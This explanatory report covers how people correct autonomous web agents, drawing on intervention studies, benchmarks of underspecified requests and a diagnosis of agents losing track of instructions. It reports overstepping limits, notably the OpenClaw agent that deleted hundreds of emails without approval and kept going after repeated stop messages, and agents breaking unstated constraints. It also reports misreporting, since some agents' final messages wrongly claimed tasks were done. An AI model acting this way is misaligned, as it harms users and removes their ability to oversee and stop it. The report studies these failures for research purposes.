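# Why autonomous web agents still need people to correct them

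## Web agents and the ways a person can correct them

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a person's request. The person writes a sentence or two, and the agent works through one or more sites until it has a result or gives up. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it pages, runs its actions and manages its memory of the task. Computer-use agents are similar but work across a whole desktop, using files and office programs as well as a browser. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples.

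The best agents of late 2026 finish most short web tasks on their own. People still step in, often because the agent has misunderstood the request, forgotten a condition or returned something they did not want. In each case, the agent makes a mistake and carries on, the person notices at some point and corrects it, and the agent may or may not act on the correction. Researchers have mostly studied these stages one at a time, often with small groups of participants or with simulated users (language models that play the person).

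### The agent's loop

Suppose someone types "find running shoes under $100 and put a pair in my cart". The harness opens a shop's website and captures the page as a screenshot and as an accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers keep for screen readers and that lists the page's buttons, links and fields by name. The agent picks an action, such as typing "running shoes" into the search field. The harness carries out the action and captures the resulting page, which the agent uses to pick its next action. This repeats until the agent declares the task done.

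In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) treat the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. At step t, the agent receives the observation oₜ = (Vₜ, Aₜ), where Vₜ is the screenshot and Aₜ is the tree, and chooses its next action based on this and all earlier observations and actions. In the shoe buyer's case, the hidden part includes the stock on the next page of results and anything the buyer cares about but did not type.

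The agent might next set the price filter to a maximum of 100, get a shorter list, click on a pair and find a menu of sizes. The request gave no size, so the agent can guess, look for one in an old order, or ask. Then it presses "add to cart" and reports back. The whole errand takes seven or eight actions, which is close to the average of seven to nine in CowCorpus, a set of 400 recordings that Guo and colleagues collected from 20 people. The loop has no built-in step for consulting the buyer, so either the agent chooses to ask as its next action or the buyer interrupts.

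Some web agents no longer work one click at a time. Microsoft argues that this fixed loop made sense when models had limited ability to reason and recover from errors, but has since become a bottleneck. Its Webwright system instead writes programs, opening and discarding browsers as it develops them. More conventional agents have also moved toward code. In the tests reported in *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), code, file operations and direct calls to software interfaces made up 78% of the activity of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A person watching has fewer chances to stop a script that does twenty things at once than an agent that makes twenty separate clicks.

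### Misreadings, slips and taste

Now the buyer opens the cart and finds a pair of shoes they do not want. Quite different things may have gone wrong.

The agent may have misread the request and pursued a different task from the one the buyer meant. For example, it may have ignored the price limit and chosen a $140 pair. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues stepped in when agents overlooked a stated price or city. XLANG Lab found that agents also lose explicit conditions, such as a required file format, during long tasks, so an agent that understood the price limit at first may no longer be following it by step forty. Conditions can also change late in a task. In one of the lab's tasks, about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and the agent keeps applying the old rule.

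An agent may also understand the request but make a mistake operating the page. For example, it may click a price filter that fails to apply, then go on to shop from the full list. XLANG Lab built a hotel-booking task around this kind of mistake. A promotional pop-up keeps moving, so the agent aims correctly at the close button in its screenshot but clicks where the button used to be.

An agent can also follow every word of a request and still choose something the buyer hates, such as $85 running shoes in bright orange. Guo and colleagues heard about a similar problem with toothpaste. People often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent's steps go against their preference.

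The toothpaste case is hard to classify because it depends on whether the person had a brand in mind from the start. If they did, the request was underspecified, the agent guessed, and a question at the start would have settled it. If they discovered the preference only on seeing the wrong tube, even the most careful reading of the request could not have revealed it. Guo and colleagues classify both the ignored price limit and the unstated brand as preference misalignment. That is reasonable from the user's side, since in both cases they didn't get what they wanted. But these are different problems for someone trying to fix the agent, because the request included the price limit but not the brand.

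These cases also differ in what the agent could have noticed. A slip usually leaves a visible sign on the page, such as shoes above $100 still in the list. After a misreading, the pages can look fine to the agent because it compares them with its own wrong version of the task. When the problem is the buyer's taste, neither the page nor the request contains the missing fact, and only the buyer knows it unless the harness has kept something useful from earlier purchases.

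### Where a person can act

A person can correct the agent at several points, roughly in this order:

- The agent asks a question, such as which size to buy, and the person answers.
- The agent presents a plan or its next action, and the person approves or refuses it. The payment button is an obvious place for this.
- The person pauses the run to look at what has happened, without changing anything yet.
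- The person overrides a single step, for instance by blocking the click on the orange pair and choosing the black one.
- The person takes over the browser and does a stretch of the work by hand, perhaps to get past a captcha.
- The person hands control back, and the agent continues from whatever page it finds.
- The person rejects the finished result, and then asks again or does the job without the agent.

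The buyer can answer questions or give approval only if the agent stops. An agent that is confidently wrong about the price limit has no reason to ask about it, but if it stops for approval before paying, the buyer could still spot the $140. Pausing, overriding and taking over all require the buyer to be watching. The buyer can reject the result without having watched, but by then the time has been spent, and sometimes the money too. In the study by Guo and colleagues, some participants stopped the agent before it had made any error, to prevent mistakes they could not undo.

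Corrections also differ in how much they convey, since an answer comes in words and an override is only a click. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the person's actions enter the same history as the agent's, so after a handback the agent has a record that the buyer went back and chose the black pair, but not of the reason. The buyer may have found the orange pair ugly, seen better reviews for the black pair, or found that the orange pair had sold out in their size. Each reason would call for different behaviour next time.

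### How well the strongest agents do

Short web tasks are close to solved. Online-Mind2Web consists of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that runs it, classes a task as hard if a human needs at least eleven steps. An agent called Browser Use Cloud leads Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, last updated on 16 April 2026, with 97.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has 93.0%, a figure taken from OpenAI's launch announcement without public raw data. A setup built on Claude Opus 4.6 has 90.53%, with all 300 results published. Claude 3.5's computer-use version scored 29.0% overall and 14.9% on the hard tasks. Each score is for a whole setup, meaning a model plus its tools and policy, so the scores do not rank the models themselves. Princeton HAL also tracks the benchmark on its *Online Mind2Web* page, but has paused adding new models while it works on measuring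 reliability.

Short desktop tasks look similar. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* had the top agent at 90.2% in August 2026.

*Odysseys*, by Jang, Koh and colleagues, tests agents on 200 longer tasks drawn from real browsing sessions, such as comparing products across several shops or planning a trip through several services. The strongest models succeeded on 44.5% of them. The benchmark also measures efficiency by dividing the score on a task's grading rubric by the number of steps. Even the frontier agents reached only 1.15%, about what a perfect run of 87 steps would earn. The 44.5% is probably out of date, because in May 2026 Russ Salakhutdinov, one of the benchmark's authors, congratulated the Webwright team on taking first place. His post, which Backlist picked up, didn't include a score.

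The most recent results come from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 desktop and web tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Graders check the final state of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, the strict (or binary) score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. In June 2026 the best strict score was 20.6%. The later figures below come from Steel.dev's standings for this benchmark and, for the newest model, from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

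| System | Version of the test | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, run by the benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.0, offline subset, best of three runs | 69.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, offline subset | 72.6% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | 89% | 55% |

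The rows cannot be ranked fairly because their tasks and grading differ. On its own version of the test, Fable 5.2 did not score much higher than the best earlier Claude model, which had already reached 87% partial and 53% strict.

A fully completed task contributes 100% to the partial score, so the two columns together give the average score on unfinished tasks: about 43% for Opus 4.8, 62% for Fable 5.1, and 76% for Fable 5.2. The changes between versions make the exact trend unreliable, but the upward direction seems clear. When one of the newest agents fails at a long task, most of what it delivers is right, and the person checking has to find the errors.

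Long runs also make it less likely that anyone is watching. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's time per OSWorld 2.0 task at about 40 minutes in simulated conditions, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a long time for a person to watch a browser, and a misreading in the first few minutes can easily go unnoticed until the end of the run.

### What a fully worded task leaves untested

To score agents, benchmark designers need tasks whose right answer follows from the instruction and from what the agent can find in the environment. XLANG Lab removed tasks that remained ambiguous after review. Where too many different outputs might have counted as correct, it tightened the instruction or dropped the task. This is sensible for scoring, but it filters out many of the underspecified requests that people make. Some instructions also include a stopping point. The instruction in the hotel task,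 as Steel.dev reproduces it, is to select a particular suite and stop before the user enters personal information. A customer in a hurry would more likely say "book me the suite" and leave the agent to work out where to stop.

The benchmarks also mostly leave out the person. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of facts. Six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on those six and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the models. Ten tasks change while the agent works, as new messages come in. The simulated user does not pause the agent, take control and hand it back, or reject a choice as a matter of taste. A score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web is therefore good evidence that an agent can follow a clear instruction on a live website, but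 it does little to show how often the agent's user will have to step in.

Guo and colleagues report that current agents often continue past critical decision points without consulting the person, and that when they do stop, they often ask for unnecessary confirmation. An agent makes both mistakes if it asks whether to open the price filter and then puts a $140 pair in the cart without asking. Making it stop more often would catch more bad purchases but add more pointless questions, and making it stop less often would do the reverse. To improve on both at once, the agent needs some idea of when this buyer would have stepped in and why. It also needs some idea of whether a correction such as "not orange" applies to this pair or to every pair from now on. It is still unclear how much of this an agent can learn from the person and from the record of earlier runs.

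## When and why people step in

Much of the direct evidence on how people correct web agents comes from CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 runs used in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, which Huq, Wang and colleagues published in February 2026. Every participant used CowPilot, a browser extension that several of the same researchers had released a year earlier. The recordings could therefore capture only the interventions that CowPilot's controls allowed.

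### How CowPilot shares control

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension in which the agent proposes one step at a time. The extension highlights the button or field the agent plans to use and briefly explains why. The step goes ahead unless the person objects within five seconds.

If the person rejects a step or presses pause, the agent stops and they use the page normally. CowPilot records what they do, and GPT-4o converts the raw browser events into a short list of actions in the agent's format. For example, it combines the thirteen keystrokes in "running shoes" into one typing action, and it removes stray mouse movements. When the person presses resume, the agent picks its next step with that list in its history. The person can take over and hand back control as often as they like.

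This spares people from approving every click, but it also means that CowPilot treats five seconds of doing nothing as consent.

Huq and colleagues tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on self-hosted websites, with three of the authors acting as users. The agent, running on GPT-4o, completed 48% of the tasks alone, the users completed 89% alone, and together they completed 95%. In the shared runs, the users took an average of 1.14 of the 7.50 steps, or 15.2%, compared with 9.93 steps when they worked alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the agent completed 4% of the tasks alone and 81% with help. The users took almost half the steps in those shared runs and completed fewer tasks than they did without an agent.

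The jump from 48% to 95% is large enough to take seriously, at least for the agents of early 2025. The advantage over people working alone is much less certain. It amounts to about five runs out of 81 if each author attempted all 27 tasks, and the authors were using a tool they had designed. The study also couldn't show much about taste, since the tasks came from a benchmark and the authors had no personal use for the results. They stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or did something plainly wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order.

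### The people and their tasks

For CowCorpus, 20 people aged between 20 and 30 received $10 each to work with a GPT-4o agent on live websites for an hour or more. Each person did the same ten tasks from Mind2Web, an established set of web tasks, and ten of their own choosing. The set tasks included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000 and comparing the mileage of the first two used BMW X5s on a car dealer's site.

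About 58% of the tasks people chose for themselves were lookups, such as finding the price of the latest Honda SUV. Shopping and bookings made up less than 5%, so few tasks depended on a person's taste, as the toothpaste purchase did.

People performed an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps on assigned tasks and 0.9 out of 7.0 on their own tasks. This is surprising because people should be fussier about things they actually want. The most likely explanation is that their own tasks were shorter and mostly had factual answers, but the data can't confirm this.

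Runs averaged about two minutes on the set tasks and a minute and a half on the others, so watching from start to finish was practical. But participants were almost exactly neutral on whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, with an average rating of 4.05 on a seven-point scale. The agent's steps took up most of the time, and the person had to keep watching during them.

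### A mismatch in the step counts

The published figures for how much of the work people did are inconsistent. The CowCorpus paper reports totals of 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. But 200 set tasks at an average of 1.6 human steps and 200 free-choice tasks at 0.9 come to only 500 human steps. The same calculation for the agent gives 2,640 steps.

Rounding could shift either sum by at most about 20 steps, so the agent's two figures are within about 4% of each other. The human figures differ by a factor of nearly three. People did about 16% of the steps according to the averages and 35% according to the totals. The developers' general CowCorpus model card repeats the totals but doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

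Discarded attempts are an unlikely cause. Participants could try a task up to three times and submit the run they preferred, but counting the extra attempts would have raised the agent's total too. A more plausible guess, which the paper doesn't confirm, is that someone counted the human actions before CowPilot merged the raw browser events, which would inflate only the human figure.

Another part of the paper allows a rough check. To train models that predict interventions, the researchers prepared 1,498 steps from participants who had intervened. People stepped in at about one in eight of these steps, or roughly 190 times. If people took 500 steps in total, the average intervention lasted two or three steps, but if they took 1,476, it lasted nearly eight, about as long as a whole run. The check isn't decisive because the researchers may have dropped some runs while preparing this data,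 but the lower figure looks much more believable. It is also close to the 15.2% from the original CowPilot study.

### What made people step in

The CowCorpus researchers used participants' notes and open-ended answers to identify three broad reasons for intervening. They give examples of each reason but don't count how often it came up.

People often stepped in because the agent had made an error or got stuck. In one case, it chose a location from a drop-down menu before it had finished searching for the product. In others, it repeated an action that did nothing, until the person broke the loop with a few clicks and let it carry on.

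People also stepped in when the agent departed from what they wanted, either by ignoring a stated condition, such as the weather "in Pittsburgh", or by selecting the wrong toothpaste when the request named no brand. For the toothpaste buyers, watching was partly a way to find out what they wanted before it was too late to change the order.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, includes a user who asked for an update to a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. Repeating a request is a reasonable correction when the request was complete and the agent misread it, but it would not have helped with an incomplete request like "buy toothpaste".

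The third reason was that some pages were too difficult for the agent. Participants helped with captchas, drop-down menus, shifting layouts, and links or components that had failed to load. The researchers also count cases here in which participants stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, especially in tasks they were repeating because of an earlier error.

That last group doesn't fit well under page difficulty. These people had stopped trusting the agent at a particular point, and the error that made them wary may have happened in an attempt they never submitted. The recording would then show someone interrupting an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a model trained on such recordings would have no information about the cause.

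In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of other kinds of agent work, participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. People got the work moving again in 76.0% of the 588 difficulties, and agents recovered on their own in 23.0%. People most often added context or clarified requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

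Programmers seem to interrupt for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to a vendor's summary, Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, 32% of human interruptions were to supply missing technical context, 17% were because the agent seemed stuck or slow, and 7% were because the person had received enough help to continue alone. The last reason is not a complaint about the agent, and it has no equivalent in the CowCorpus list.

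These percentages don't carry over directly to browsing. The takeover figure is probably also very low partly because of the tools. A person who can type advice has less need to take over, whereas CowPilot users correct the agent by doing the step themselves. Still, both sets of figures suggest that people very often step in to supply information the agent lacks. GPT-4o's loops and trouble with menus should become rarer as agents improve, and probably already have on short tasks, but even a better agent can't look up a brand preference that nobody has written down.

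### Measuring how a person intervenes

Reasons are hard to extract from a log of clicks, but timing and control are easy. The CowCorpus researchers calculate four measures for each participant, pooling all of that person's runs:

- **Frequency** is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. An unbroken stretch of human steps counts as one intervention, however long it lasts.
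- **Intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- **Position** shows how late the human steps come. Step t in a run of T steps has the value t/T, and the measure is the average of these values over all the person's own steps.
- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step.

Suppose the shoe buyer's run has ten steps. The agent does the first four and selects the orange pair. The buyer takes over for steps 5 and 6, going back and choosing the black pair. The agent does steps 7 to 9, and the buyer makes the payment at step 10. The buyer intervenes twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 0.2. The buyer does three steps and the agent does seven, so the intensity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The position is the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which is 0.7. The buyer hands control back after one of the two interventions,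 so the handback rate is 0.5.

The example also shows a weakness in the handback rate, which the payment lowers even though nothing was left to hand back. On this measure, a cautious buyer who always makes the final click themselves would look similar to one who had given up on the agent.

Position has a related problem, because people who keep control will appear to intervene later than people who return it, even when both step in at the same point. If the buyer takes over at step 5 and finishes the run alone, the position is 0.75. If the buyer takes over at step 5 but returns control after step 6 and does nothing more, it is 0.55.

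### Four styles from twenty people

The researchers then grouped the participants with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. They set the number of groups at four in advance and named each group afterward.

| Style | How often the person steps in | When | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Infrequently | Usually late | The person tends to keep it and finish the task |
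| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | It passes back and forth |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent keeps it |
| Collaborative | At selected moments | Earlier | The person consistently returns it |

These ways of working are recognisable, and a designer could use them as rough sketches of different users. The researchers also call the groups distinct and stable, which is a lot to conclude from so little data. The four groups average only five people each, and k-means returns four groups whether or not people fall into four kinds. In the data for the prediction models, the takeover group contributed only 11 interventions and the hands-on group 37.

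The published descriptions don't quite agree, either. According to the paper, collaborative users step in earlier than others, but according to the developers' CowCorpus model card for that group, they usually step in later in the task. Both could be true if almost everyone tends to intervene in the second half of a run, with collaborative users slightly ahead of the rest. The developers' card for the hands-on group lists 37 runs, while the paper reports 37 interventions, so at least one of these descriptions contains an error.

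A person's style of stepping in may also change with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the coding agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. If people using web agents change in the same way, someone who seems hands-on in their first hour may behave quite differently after a month. CowCorpus can't show such a change, because most participants completed all their tasks in about an hour.

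The hands-off group is the hardest to interpret. The CowCorpus researchers describe its members as people who rarely intervene, but they leave the group out of their prediction experiments because it contains no interventions. For someone who never steps in, position and handback rate are both zero divided by zero. K-means needs a number for each, so the researchers had to choose one, and their choice helped determine which cluster these people were assigned to.

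A run without interventions may mean that the agent did everything right. It may also mean that the person stopped paying attention, missed an error despite watching, or noticed a mistake and let it go, perhaps because the task was to book a flight to Miami that nobody was going to take. CowPilot would record all of these cases the same way, as a series of steps that nobody objected to within five seconds. Checking the results of these runs separately would at least distinguish satisfied users from those who let errors through.

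These people had agreed to sit and watch for two minutes at a time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, points out that background work gives users fewer chances to see what is happening and to intervene before an action takes effect. If an agent spends 40 minutes on a task while its user is doing something else, the user's silence is very weak evidence of approval.

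## How a request becomes the wrong task

Someone who asks for "running shoes under $100" may leave out their size because it seems obvious to them, or forget to mention that they need the shoes by Saturday. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that users may lack the time or knowledge to spell everything out. A first-time employer hiring a freelancer may not know that the choice between a fixed and an hourly price matters. People discover other preferences only when they see the options, as the toothpaste buyers in CowCorpus did.

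The agent therefore often has to fill gaps. How much harm a gap does, and whether anyone notices, depends on what is missing.

### Missing goals and missing limits

Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench from 48 tasks that agents carry out with software tools rather than in a browser, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a folder. They wrote one complete version of each task and six versions with something vague or missing. The gaps concerned three kinds of information:

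- **Goal:** the result the person wants.
- **Context:** the inputs, sources and other details needed to produce it.
- **Constraints:** limits on what the agent may do, such as which data it may open and when it needs approval.

The shoe buyer's goal is to have a pair of running shoes in the cart. The right shop and account are context, and "don't pay yet" is a constraint. The $100 limit is probably part of the goal here, because it describes the result.

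The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if it produced the required output and went through the required steps. It was compliant if it stayed within the limits in the full version, even if the agent had received a version without them.

| What was wrong with the request | Completion | Compliance | Success |
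|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, a vague or missing goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Vague or missing constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points. Most runs with vague or missing constraints would therefore seem finished to someone who looked only at the output.

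The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design. The agents weren't told the rules, and the researchers deliberately gave them tools whose use would break those rules. The drop in completion under unclear goals is also somewhat exaggerated, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not having finished.

To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task:

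J′ = (1 − C)J + CF

The success estimate combines whether the run succeeded, whether the agent asked a question, and the average success on the complete version of the request. It rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing.

Those figures also allow a rough estimate of how often agents asked. No run with missing constraints succeeded without a question, so the whole 3.2% comes from runs in which the agent asked. If about three-quarters of those runs would have succeeded with full information, agents asked in only about 4% of runs with missing constraints. The same estimate for missing goals is roughly 30%. Agents seem to ask mostly when they can't see how to continue, and a missing constraint doesn't stop them from continuing.

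Performance on complete requests was a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete versions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on the incomplete ones, where Sol averaged 17.0%, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The lack of answers doesn't explain the reversal, since the models ranked in the same order in the estimates. Benchmarks with carefully worded tasks, such as Online-Mind2Web, may therefore be of little use for predicting which agent copes best with a hurried request.

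### The same task in different people's words

Huang and colleagues removed information systematically. People also add conditions, or replace a precise instruction with a loose one. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this with 74 web tasks. In 38, the agent looks for information on live websites, and in the other 36 it acts on a replica of a real site, such as by sending an email or booking a stay.

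A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 invented people. Each of 11 subject areas had an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user working to a deadline. For each task, the model received a profile with 37 traits and the original instruction, which it used as a private checklist of what would satisfy the person. It then wrote a request in that person's words. The agent could ask up to five questions, and it saw only the request and the answers.

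Nine models attempted each task once with the original instruction and once as worded by each of its four personas, for a total of 3,330 runs. The main score is the share of the original requirements that the agent met. It averaged 0.689 with the original wording and 0.441 with the personas' wording, a fall of 36%. Every model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. Of the four groups, experts' requests had the highest average score, at 0.504, and older adults' the lowest, at 0.402.

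This score measures agents against the original instruction, which they never saw, so agent errors don't explain the whole drop. In one task, the original instruction named three businesses, but the older persona asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but met none of the scored requirements. To separate such cases from real failures, Li and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of the 1,230 persona runs that scored below the same model's run with the original wording.

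| Main cause | Share of the 1,230 losing runs |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on a requirement the person had expressed but still missed it | 59.9% |
| The person had never expressed the requirements that the agent missed | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped before the last step because the person had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the last step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent never worked on a requirement the person had expressed | 2.1% |

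Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying what the user said through a long sequence of actions. In one example, a practical user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it two out of five and objected to the list of options.

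The 59.9% is a loose estimate, though. It includes both misreadings and slips, since an agent that understands a requirement but clicks the wrong filter also counts as having worked on it. The split between the first two rows depends on a model's judgment of whether the person had expressed a requirement. Two human annotators agreed with that judgment 84.7% and 88.1% of the time, but the model marked more than four-fifths of requirements as expressed, so much of the agreement could be due to chance.

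Chance probably inflates the top row too. Each model had only one try per wording, and an agent that misses a requirement one time in five will sometimes meet it with the original wording and miss it with a persona's. That run then counts as a loss even though the wording made no difference. Chance also produces gains, so it shouldn't change the average fall from 0.689 to 0.441 much, but it does affect a list of losses, which leaves those gains out.

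In 138 of the 343 losing runs on tasks where the agent had to do something on a site, the agent stopped where the user had asked it to. In one, an older user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent prepared an offer of $1,800 and left it unsent, as asked, and the automatic checker gave it zero. An agent trained to raise that score would learn to send the offer before the price was confirmed.

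Simulated users weren't always satisfied even when a run met every requirement. They gave the top rating to 62.7% of fully successful runs that began with a persona's request, compared with 84.1% for the original wording. They also believed the agent had done the job in 56% of 800 failed runs on action tasks, which fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Some of those runs were requested stops, but in others the agent's final message was wrong.

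### Giving the agent a profile or making it ask

To test whether agents fail because they don't know the person, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra on the 296 persona requests with the user's profile added. Its score fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agent used the profiles to write longer answers for experts, who became more satisfied, and shorter ones for older adults. But the shorter answers left out things the older adults needed, and their score on information tasks fell by 0.070. An agent can learn from a profile that someone likes brief answers, but not the price or date they forgot to mention.

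In another rerun, GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before it acted. On persona requests, it asked each user an average of 2.4 questions, but this didn't help, and its score went from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with the original wording, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of those 36 tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. In the five new failures, the simulated user answered with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as a different year, and the agent followed it.

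In the main experiment, agents often asked about the wrong things. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably reasonable, because agents often asked for confirmation when users wanted to review a draft before it went out. But agents rarely asked questions on information tasks, where questions would have been most useful because users left out the most. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of those runs.

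Even after asking a well-aimed question, agents often failed to meet the missing requirement. They met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks.

These results suggest that agents shouldn't be forced to ask a question every time, but they don't show that good questions are useless. Deciding when an answer is worth the interruption is a separate problem. The reruns also covered only one model, and the simulated user tended to invent details, which made questions riskier than they might be with a real person.

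### How a stated requirement gets lost

The shoe buyer's price limit appears once, at the start of the run. By step forty the agent has a long history of pages and clicks, and the current page often suggests what to do next. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents still depend on the request at that point.

Researchers took moments from recorded runs in three simulated environments: household chores, science experiments and an online shop called WebShop. They replaced the request with "xxxx" but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. Although the instructions allowed the models to ask for clarification, GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 94.6% of its responses in WebShop, 81.3% in the household setting and 36.7% in the science one.

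Whether GPT-5.6 Sol acted depended heavily on what had just happened. In the household setting, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a specific next step, and 28.9% of the time when a choice was still open. In a shop, when every option on a page is already selected, buying looks like the next step, whether or not the product is the right one.

This isn't conclusive by itself, because a half-finished order gives some idea of what the buyer wanted, so continuing it may be a sensible guess. Liu and colleagues therefore also replaced the request with a different one that made the recorded next action wrong. Suppose the recorded agent chose blue shoes, but the new request is for red ones. An agent that uses the request should change its choice, even though the page is the same.

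They ran this test at several points while training seven smaller open models on recordings of agents at work. In most settings, the models repeated the old, wrong action more often as training went on. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. During training, attention to the request fell overall and attention to the current observation rose.

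A likely explanation is that a model can predict the next click in a recording either by checking the page against the request or by continuing the familiar sequence. Both methods give the right answer on the recordings, so ordinary training doesn't force the model to learn to check the page.

Many harnesses could easily have the model repeat the request before each action, but doing so didn't solve the problem. An agent can repeat a requirement without acting on it. In one case, a trained model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

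The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose changes the training instead. For each recorded response, they measure how hard it is for the model to predict under the true request (L₁) and under a similar but different one (L₂). If the model is using the request, the response should be harder to predict under the wrong one, so the ratio ρ = L₂/L₁ should be high. They add a penalty to the training objective whenever the ratio falls below ρ₀, its value before training:

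penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

This modestly raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar tasks, from 42.5% to 47.6%. The training experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol was included only in the "xxxx" test, so it is unclear whether the strongest agents lose track of requests for the same reason.

### When the instruction itself disappears

In those experiments, the request was either deliberately altered or still available to the model. In a long run, the harness can also remove part of the request by accident. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and when the window fills up, the harness may replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

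In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described what may be the best-known case. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until told. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. In screenshots described by Willison (2026), Yue sends increasingly urgent messages over about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

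Yue said the workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the instruction existed only in the chat. OpenClaw also has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent wrote the instruction there afterwards.

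Compaction is a plausible explanation, though not a certain one. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she still wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction would explain why the agent began deleting emails, but not why it continued after several new messages telling it to stop.

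Afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply isn't good evidence that the agent had retained the rule, because Yue's question had just repeated it.

If Yue is right, compaction removed a constraint from a complete request. The rest of the request, cleaning up the inbox, was still clear enough to carry out. In this situation, the agents in AM-Bench completed 77.5% of tasks and broke the rules in every task they completed.

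### Going beyond what the person allowed

Agents can also overstep in much shorter runs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented user whose agent was supposed to suggest emails to delete but deleted some itself. The emails were unimportant, so a test that checked only for harm would have found nothing wrong.

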